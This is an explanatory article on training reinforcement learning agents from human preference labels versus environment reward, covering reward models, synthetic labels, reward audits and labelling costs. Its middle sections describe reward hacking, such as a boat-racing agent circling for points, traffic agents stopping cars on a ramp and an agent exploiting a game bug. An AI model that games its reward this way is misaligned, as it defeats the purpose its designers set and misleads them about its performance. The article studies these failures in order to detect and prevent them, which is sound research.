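# Human preference labels and environment reward as training signals for agents, and when to use each

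## Two ways to tell an agent which of its attempts was better

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a robot simulator or a suite of software tests, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The score can come from a rule that the designer wrote in advance and the environment applies to what happened. It can also come from people who watch the agent and say which of two attempts they prefer. Researchers have used both signals to improve agents that already work. The choice between them affects what the agent learns, how much training costs and how training can go wrong.

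### A Minecraft agent that collects wood

Suppose an agent has to collect wood in Minecraft, a block-building video game. Tree chopping is one of the tasks in *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019), which pairs a large set of recorded human play with matching tasks for agents. The agent receives video frames from the player's point of view, as a human player would, and responds with key presses and mouse movements. The game advances 20 times a second. The agent's policy is the learned rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, as a sequence of observations and actions. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, such as two seconds of hacking at a trunk.

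Environment reward is a number that the simulator, game or test program computes from what happened, with no person judging. In the tree-chopping task of Guss and colleagues the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe, earns 1 for each unit of wood, and finishes when it has 64. The sum of the environment reward over a trajectory is the return, so an attempt that brings in five logs has a return of 5. Many texts, among them Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

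$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h)$$

Here τ is a trajectory of H steps, and r(s_h, a_h) is the reward for taking action a_h in situation s_h. With γ = 1, the return is the number of logs. With γ = 0.99, a log that arrives at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the return. The examples below use γ = 1.

Designers set different reward rules for collecting wood. *MineRL* rewards every log up to 64. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) gives 1 point for each of the first four logs and nothing for the fifth, because collecting wood is only the first stage of a longer task, making an iron pickaxe, which is worth 140 points in all. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) bases the reward on the change in the player's inventory, so a block that the agent breaks but doesn't pick up does not count.

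Suppose the agent makes two attempts, one that yields five logs and one that yields four. A person can watch clips of both and choose the better one. Alternatively, a program can choose the attempt with the higher return, which takes no human time. Under the *MineRL* rule, it chooses the five-log attempt. Under the rule that stops rewarding logs after the fourth, both attempts earn the same reward for wood, so the program can't choose between them.

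Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, used both human judgement and environment reward with Minecraft agents that could already follow instructions. They had the agent attempt a task about a hundred times, then selected a group of good attempts and a group of bad ones. For collecting wood, where the game supplies a reward, they took the attempts with the highest returns as good and those with the lowest as bad. For climbing a hillside, which they treated as a subjective task, people judged the attempts.

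For some tasks, human preference labels are the only option. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) chose four Minecraft tasks for which they expected a reward rule to be hard to write. One was to create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Another was to build a house in the style of the surrounding village without damaging the village. They planned for human raters to read the task description, watch videos of two agents and say which had done better. The competition used these judgments only to rank the finished agents, but judgments of the same form can also train an agent.

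### Turning comparisons into a score

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the training of agents on comparisons to two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who introduced it independently in 2011. Early systems worked on small problems, often with hand-coded features of the behaviour. The best-known paper on the approach, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), brought it to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy, and used neural networks for the score as well. The paper applied the approach to Atari games and to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

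Their judges saw two clips, each one to two seconds long. A judge could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair dropped out of the data. The answers are preference labels. A reward model is a network trained on such labels to predict a score, which the agent then learns to raise. In this system the reward model gives a score r̂ to each observation and action, and the scores along a clip add up to a total for the clip. The totals predict the judge's choice through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

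$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the predicted chance that the judge prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ². Dividing through by the numerator shows that only the difference between the two totals matters:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\text{total}_2-\text{total}_1)}$$

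Suppose the reward model gives the first wood-chopping clip a total of 5 and the second a total of 4. With a difference of 1, the chance that the judge prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so totals of 105 and 104 would also give 0.73, while totals of 10 and 8 would give 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A gap of 1 in total reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

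Training then adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{answers}}\big[\mu(1)\log p+\mu(2)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here p is the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first clip, and the pair μ records the judge's choice as (1, 0) for the first clip, (0, 1) for the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the predicted probability of choosing the first clip is 0.73, a judge who chooses it adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who chooses the second adds 1.31. Lowering the loss therefore widens the gap between the two clips' totals where judges agree with the prediction, and narrows or reverses it where they disagree.

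The formula handles careless answers poorly. If the totals are 10 and 0, the predicted chance that someone prefers the worse clip is about 1 in 22,000, and a single mistaken answer adds 10 to the loss. People make such mistakes at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the right answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. For totals of 5 and 4, the predicted chance that someone prefers the better clip becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The predicted chance of preferring the worse clip can no longer fall below 0.05, so a mistake on totals of 10 and 0 adds only about 3 to the loss.

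Once there is a reward model, three processes run at the same time. The agent practises and learns to raise the predicted score, the system picks pairs of clips from the practice and sends them to the judge, and the reward model updates on the answers so far. The judge sees only a small part of the practice, because the reward model scores the rest. The reward model also scores individual steps, although the judge compares only whole clips. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) notes that judging whole attempts is the least demanding task for the person but leaves the algorithm to work out which actions deserved the credit.

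### Synthetic labels

Many experiments with "preference" in their title use synthetic labels instead of human judgments. A synthetic label comes from a program that prefers the clip with the higher return. If one clip has five logs and the other has four, the program always picks the one with five. Christiano and colleagues used such a program alongside their human judges. It reported a tie when neither clip had earned any reward, which was fairly common in games where rewards are rare.

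Researchers use synthetic labels, which a program generates from a known reward, for speed and for measurement. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for preference-based training, explains that evaluating many algorithms with real people would take too long, and that nobody has access to a person's true reward. A program answers at once, and the experimenter can check how much of the known reward the trained agent earns. Lee and colleagues divide the average return of the preference-trained agent by that of an agent trained on the reward itself, so a score of 1 means the two earned the same average return. A known reward can also measure performance when it produces no labels. In *DIP-RL* (2023), a preference learner starts from 25 human demonstrations of collecting wood in Minecraft and never receives the reward of 1 per log, which the experimenters use only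 for evaluation.

Lee and colleagues stress that a judge who always picks the higher return does not realistically represent a person, so they built programs that make errors in controlled ways. One follows the Bradley–Terry formula with returns in place of predicted scores, so it would choose five logs over four 73 per cent of the time. Another picks the higher return and then flips its answer with probability 0.1. A third gives extra weight to the end of the clip, as a forgetful viewer might.

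Even these programs pick the better attempt using the environment reward, with noise added. An experiment with synthetic labels can therefore show how well an algorithm learns from comparisons, but not whether people would have wanted something that the reward leaves out. This matters less for Zhao and colleagues' wood collectors, because there the program's labels are the intended standard, not a substitute for human judgment.

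### Who judges, in what form, and how the verdict enters training

The phrase "human preferences versus reward" runs together three questions that have separate answers.

A person or the environment usually judges an agent's attempts, but *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, to compare scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts. The labels have the same form as human preference labels, though a person doesn't provide them.

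Another difference is whether the judgement is a number or a ranking. The environment normally supplies numbers and people normally supply comparisons, though neither has to. Wirth and colleagues cite a system in which an expert rates trajectories numerically. They also note that ratings imply a ranking, but the ratings can't be recovered from a ranking. For example, an attempt that yields five logs gets the same label whether the other attempt yields four or none.

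A ranking doesn't record how much better one attempt was than another, but disagreement among judges can partly recover this. If many people compare the same two clips and 73 per cent choose the first, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a gap of 1 between their scores; if 95 per cent do, it implies a gap of about 3. These estimates depend on the formula describing the judges fairly well, and they leave the absolute level of the scores unknown. Christiano and colleagues therefore had to set that level by convention, shifting the predicted scores to an average of zero. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly treats a preference as a weaker form of feedback than a numerical reward, but its theoretical analysis reaches the same guarantee for both on how many attempts the agent needs.

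Comparisons made by a person or a program can train a reward model, as above. They can also go into a direct preference loss, which makes preferred trajectories more likely relative to rejected ones and needs no reward model. Zhao and colleagues train this way, adjusting only the 512 numbers that encode the agent's goal and leaving the policy network unchanged. Because environment reward is already a number, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can also maximise the return directly. The size of each reward then matters, whereas Zhao and colleagues use the returns only to sort attempts into better and worse.

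The combinations below all come from actual training runs.

| Training run | Who judges | Form of the judgement | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, human labels | Person | Comparison of two clips | Reward model |
| Christiano and colleagues, synthetic labels | Program using the environment reward | Comparison of two clips | Reward model |
| Christiano and colleagues, variant without comparisons | Program using the environment reward | Total reward of a clip | Reward model |
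| Christiano and colleagues, baseline | Environment | Number | Maximised directly |
| Zhao and colleagues, collecting wood | Program using the environment reward | Best and worst attempts | Direct preference loss |
| Zhao and colleagues, climbing | Person | Better and worse attempts | Direct preference loss |
| *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* | Vision-language model | Ranking of two or more attempts | Reward model |

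Training on human labels usually differs from maximising environment reward in all three respects: the judge, the form of the judgement, and how the judgement enters training. If one agent ends up better, the cause may be the judge, the loss of numerical scores, or errors in the reward model. Synthetic labels, which are generated from the environment reward, help to separate these causes. If they replace human labels in the same training system, only the judge changes. Comparing them with direct training on the reward keeps the environment's standard and shows the effect of changing the form of the judgement and how it enters training.

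## Checking whether the environment reward measures what is wanted

Training on environment reward, directly or through synthetic labels, improves an agent only by the standard written into the reward. The designer therefore has to check how far that standard differs from what they want, a difference called the specification gap. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. The designer can find many gaps before training with some arithmetic and a small set of clips of behavior, but has to check again afterwards because training changes what the agent does.

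### Where gaps come from

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the game's score. Human players try to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. The score was a proxy, a quantity used in place of what is wanted because it is easier to measure.

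A reward can also leave out something that matters. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes agents trained to set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. The reward covered public health and the economy but left out political consequences. Agents with larger networks earned a higher reward by tightening the rules early, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Their policy was worse under an objective that included political consequences, because people may resist strict rules when they see few signs of infection.

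Sometimes the problem is a bug in the simulator. Pan and colleagues also rewarded an agent in Riverraid, an Atari flying game, for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. Reading the reward rule would not have revealed this bug.

Two other faults are harder to spot. A reward can include every relevant quantity but weight them wrongly, or it can match the goal exactly but arrive too rarely for the agent to learn from it.

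### Wrong weights: the price of a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the return for two imagined trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher return to the trip that ended in a crash.

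The other two passed this test, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each reward would tolerate. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, as in an example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. If the car succeeds with probability p, the expected return of driving equals that of staying parked when

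$$10p-50(1-p)=0,\qquad p=\tfrac{5}{6}$$

Under this reward, driving beats staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. On a 10 km route, that allows a crash about every 55 km, or after five complete trips and half of a sixth. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving beat staying parked for a car that crashed at 2,000 times the estimated rate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply.

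With a larger crash penalty, an agent that still drives badly may learn that it earns the most reward by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper weight as the driving improves. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving researchers put too little effort into reward design.

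### Sparse rewards and faulty repairs

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure matches many goals exactly. But an agent that never succeeds gets the same return every time and has nothing to learn from. So designers often add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for behaviour that should lead to success. Knox and colleagues found them in 13 of the 19 driving papers. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. According to DeepMind (2020), the targets in the boat race were a shaping reward that made circling the best policy.

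There is a safe way to shape a reward. The designer picks a function Φ that measures how promising a situation s is, and adds this amount when the agent moves from s to s′:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose Φ is higher the closer a Minecraft agent stands to a tree, and the discount factor γ is 1. The agent gains reward by walking towards the tree and loses the same amount by walking back, so walking back and forth earns nothing. If γ is below 1 and the trajectory never ends, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so attempts that start in the same state are still ranked in the same order.

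Most designers do not work this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it became thirsty with probability 0.1. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

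Every algorithm available to participants could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward. Fifty-three per cent submitted a reward whose best policy differed from the best policy for the task in at least one layout of the food and water.

For example, one participant gave rewards of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the agent maximises their sum over time. Standing at the water and drinking earns 0.3 per step indefinitely. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent reaches it without getting thirsty. It earns 2.7 on the way there and about 10 while eating, since thirst takes ten steps on average to return. It then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step,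 which is less than it earns by staying at the water. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants judged situations one at a time like this, while 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up.

The layout of the test mattered too. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right policy, but only 14 did with them in opposite corners. A designer who checked only the easy layout would have accepted 11 faulty rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe the general problem that designers write a reward with certain scenarios in mind and the agent later meets others.

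Adjusting the reward until a trained agent behaves well is a poor way to check the reward, because it tests the reward and the learning algorithm together. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the task. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. How well a reward worked with one discount factor barely predicted how well it worked with the other.

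### Stronger agents find more of the gap

A reward that worked for a weak agent can fail for a stronger one. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and Riverraid. For each, they also defined a true reward, used only for evaluation. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell while the flawed reward stayed level or rose. In four of those five, it fell suddenly because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

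In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed high because the highway traffic didn't have to slow down.

An example with invented numbers shows why stopping increased the reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one wants to join. If it merges at 20 metres per second and the others slow to 25, the average speed is 24.75. If it stops and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.5, so the reward is higher even though the stopped car's passenger never arrives.

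Pan and colleagues also measured how closely the flawed and true rewards agreed across 30 attempts, once early in training and once when the flawed reward was highest. The correlation was usually lower the second time but still positive, even in cases of reward hacking. It was negative only when average speed replaced journey time. A good correlation therefore does not prove that a reward is safe to train on.

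A flawed reward does not always do harm. In four of the nine cases the true reward did not collapse. In Riverraid, agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, and they earned more game points by surviving longer.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a strict standard for safety. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

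$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

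The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, even though the kitchen policy has the higher true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The problem remains even if only nearly optimal policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, some useful proxy is always unhackable. A designer choosing among ten saved versions of an agent can check whether the proxy and the true reward disagree on any pair, but such a check isn't possible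 for ordinary training, which moves through a continuous range of policies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is stricter than practice needs. A proxy can fail it because of pairs of policies that training would never reach, so a hackable proxy may cause no trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from a base policy, such as the agent before further training. It requires the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the agent with a lower true return than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold to prove that a policy optimal for its repaired reward has a true return no lower than the reference policy's.

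This definition also explains why a proxy reward can match what is wanted on ordinary behaviour but stop matching it after training. The correlation is an average over what the base policy does, so situations it rarely enters hardly count. In normal traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Drivers seldom stop permanently on a ramp, so the correlation contains almost no information about what happens when they do. Training moves the agent towards any behaviour with a high proxy reward, including behaviour missing from the original data. The same can happen with a reward model trained on human labels.

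Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a designer can limit the damage by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The stronger the original correlation, the smaller the penalty can be. They recommend a penalty based on how much time the agent spends in each situation and on each action, measured by the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_{\text{new}}(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1$$

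Here μ(s, a) is the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in situation s. Suppose the base policy spends a thousandth of its time stopped on the ramp and the new policy spends half. The term for stopping on the ramp is then 0.5²/0.001, or 250. If the new policy spends two thousandths of its time there instead, the term is 0.002²/0.001, or 0.004. In tests on traffic, epidemic control, blood glucose and a language model, penalties of this kind prevented the loss and still let the agent improve on its base policy.

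### A small audit

The designer can test a reward by comparing it with a person's judgement. Suppose the agent makes ten attempts. A person ranks them from best to worst without seeing the returns, and a program ranks them by return. Ten attempts make 45 pairs. If the rankings agree on 38 pairs and disagree on 7, the Kendall correlation is

$$\frac{38-7}{45}\approx 0.69$$

Muslimani and colleagues call this comparison the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Their version also handles ties:

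$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Ties need to be counted separately from disagreements because both can lower the coefficient. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, two of the ten attempts succeed, and the person ranks those two first. The reward separates 16 pairs, all in the right order, and ties the other 29. The coefficient is 16/√(45 × 16), or about 0.60, which is lower than 0.69 even though no pair is in the wrong order. Many ties suggest that the reward is too sparse, while many disagreements suggest that it measures the wrong thing.

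The position of the disagreements matters as much as their number. Both rewards below disagree with the person on exactly 7 pairs.

| Person's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank under reward A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank under reward B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Reward A reverses the person's ranking of the top four attempts, so the correlation among them is −1. Reward B reverses the bottom four but correctly orders five of the six pairs among the top four, for a correlation of 0.67. Training on A would push the agent towards the attempt that the person ranked fourth, while training on B would push it towards their favourite. Four attempts are too few to be conclusive, so the designer should record more and ask the person to rank those with the highest returns, because training will push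 the agent towards attempts like those.

A single disagreement can also be serious. With the driving returns used above, a car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above a parked car. Muslimani and colleagues take four options (a safe trip, the risky car, a parked car and a certain crash) and compare their ranking by expected return with the ranking a person would probably give. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. They disagree on whether staying parked is better than accepting a 10 per cent chance of a crash.

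### Choosing what to compare

The ten attempts should differ from one another and start from the same situation. In the grid world of hunger and thirst, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 varied trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200. To get variety, they partly trained agents on different rewards. Unusual settings are worth including even when they look easy. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a driving reward led the car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

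The person also has to be able to see what matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested simulated robots trained on rewards written by language models. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips for how fully the robot had completed its task. The rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 on simple tasks such as opening a drawer, but only 0.36 for robots that care for patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

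The two low figures had different causes. Raters scored the care robots higher than the benchmark did because the video often did not show whether a tool was touching the patient. One robot, trained to scratch an itch, at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg, while earning a high reward. Raters of such clips need to see a force reading alongside the video.

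For the humanoids, the problem was the benchmark's own reward. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the target reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. A designer can run the same check before any training by scripting an obviously bad attempt and seeing what reward it earns.

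There is some evidence that an agreement score helps designers. In the grid world, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. The practitioners picked the function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent with it. But the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the task's own performance measure, so the test did not include the errors a human judge might make.

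In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used real human judgements for a harder task, in which eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were small and results varied widely within them. The control group's average and standard error are possible only if one of its five rewards worked almost every time and the other four almost never. Setting the weights was also slow. Participants adjusted them 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

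### Repeating the audit after training

The first audit covers only behaviour that the agent or the designer had already produced. After training, the designer should mix new attempts with old ones and have the person rank them without knowing which is which. If the new attempts have higher returns but the person does not rank them higher, the agent has probably found a gap between the reward and what is wanted. Because the agent's behaviour can change suddenly, it helps to save versions throughout training and compare attempts from several of them.

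Automatic detectors cannot yet replace this check. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that flag an agent when its actions differ too much from a trusted agent's. Each detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

When the audit finds a fault, the designer can correct the reward and rank the attempts again. If people can recognise the wanted quality but nobody can write it as a rule, further corrections will not help, and the training signal has to include human labels.

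## Collecting human judgements and counting their cost

The cost of human labels depends on what the judges watch, which question they answer and how many answers training needs. Judging a two-second clip can cost less than a cent, while comparing two records of an agent's work, each an hour long, can take an expert two hours.

### What the judges watch

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped training more per clip but less per frame. Judges needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but beyond a certain length, their answering time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They aimed for the shortest clips in that range and settled on one to two seconds. A designer can look for the same point in a pilot by timing a few judges on clips of several lengths.

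A two-second clip is long enough to show how a simulated robot walks, but too short for some tasks. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the Atari game Qbert confused the judges. In the Minecraft task of building a house to match a village, two seconds would show a few blocks and little of the style. Judges of such a task need a longer clip, a sped-up recording or a view of the finished house.

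Judges can't see some quantities in a video, such as the contact forces of the care robots. They also can't see torques, the turning forces at the joints. The standard rewards for the simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, so Christiano and colleagues removed it from their tasks. A designer who wants to limit torque has to display it beside the clip or keep a separate penalty for it.

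### Which question to ask

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a labelling platform that accepts five kinds of answer. Judges can compare two clips overall, or compare them separately on qualities such as speed and posture. They can also rate a single clip as good, average or bad, draw boxes around the objects that matter, or mark the key moments. The researchers studied overall comparisons in most detail because they suit many tasks and crowd workers need little training to make them.

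Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested whether exact scores would help, by training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, which a program supplied. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards varied so widely in scale that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither form was consistently better.

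Slider feedback falls between a comparison and a score. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), the user sees two robot trajectories and sets a slider between −1, a strong preference for one, and 1, a strong preference for the other. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. A slider with steps of 0.1 has 21 positions and can carry up to 4.4 bits, although imprecise placement reduces this.

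Wilde and colleagues assume that the slider position is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches the end of the scale. They prove that, for a user who makes no errors, the worst-case error after a set of slider answers is never larger than after choices on the same pairs. Sliders also led to better learning in a driving simulation and in two user studies with a real robot. But the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features an expert has already chosen. Users also differ in how readily they push the slider to the end, so the algorithm has to estimate this too.

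*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) compared six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise comparisons, in ten simulated environments. Several kinds were competitive, and the best one varied with the environment. A program generated all the feedback, so the experiment did not measure how reliably people can provide each kind.

The answer form should separate ties from cases the judge can't assess. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) offered the same options as Christiano and colleagues, including a tie and "cannot tell". A tie is evidence that the two clips deserve similar total rewards. If the reward model predicts a 0.73 chance that the judge prefers the first clip, a tie adds 0.81 to the loss, which would fall to 0.69 if the predicted totals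 were equal. "Cannot tell" provides no such evidence, so Metcalf and colleagues discarded a pair when that was the most common answer. They needed 100 usable pairs per round, so they ordered 200, of which they discarded up to 27.

### When comparisons beat ratings in theory

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether comparisons have a mathematical advantage over ratings. A contextual bandit is a simplified problem in which the learner makes one choice per situation, and that choice doesn't affect later situations. In this paper, the learner works from a fixed set of human judgements.

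Their model allows raters to distort the scale as long as their average ratings put the options in the right order. In one example, true values run from 0 to 1 and the average rating is the square of the true value. Options worth 0.1 and 0.2 then receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. With the same random error in each rating, telling the two options apart takes about 11 times as many ratings.

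This distortion slows learning. Even if the data cover every option, the learner's shortfall in reward can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings. Halving the shortfall then takes 16 times as many ratings. With unbiased comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many.

Ji and colleagues then gave the comparisons the same bias, and the advantage disappeared. For a choice between two options, they proved that

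$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}}<0.25\,\sigma^2$$

Here n_rate and n_pref are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better option, and σ² measures the random error in the ratings. If σ² is 1, finding the better option takes less than a quarter as many ratings as comparisons. It takes fewer ratings than comparisons whenever σ² is 4 or less, which is a generous limit on a scale from 0 to 1.

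The case for comparisons depends on people being less biased when they compare clips than when they rate them. Ji and colleagues consider this likely because preference-based methods have worked well in practice, but they didn't measure it. A designer can test how repeatable each format is by asking the same judges to rate and compare the same clips on two different days. The more repeatable format has less random error, but its answers can still be biased.

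### Instructions, checks and repeated votes

Crowd workers are cheap to hire but need good instructions. Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 crowd workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. For a left-turn driving task, the researchers first labelled 300 segments themselves, then tested three set-ups with crowd workers. In the first, workers read only a description of the task. In the second, they also saw five examples with a detailed explanation of each answer. In the third, the researchers also mixed in pairs they had already labelled and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold.

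Each addition raised accuracy, and the full set-up reached 98 per cent agreement with the researchers' labels. That figure covers only the work that passed the filter, so the cost per usable label must include the cost of the rejected work. The figure also measures agreement with the experts who wrote the examples, and they may want different things from the agent's users.

Asking several people about each pair multiplies the cost. Metcalf and colleagues collected 50 votes on every pair for a simulated walker that learned to stand, walk and run. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely, rose from about 0.1 at first to 0.45 by the last round.

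Training on the pairs on which people agreed most gave lower returns than training on random pairs in two of three tasks. After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained on either the 100 pairs with the most agreement or 100 random pairs. They measured each agent's return as a fraction of what an agent trained on environment reward earned. The high-agreement pairs gave 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, while the random pairs gave 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01.

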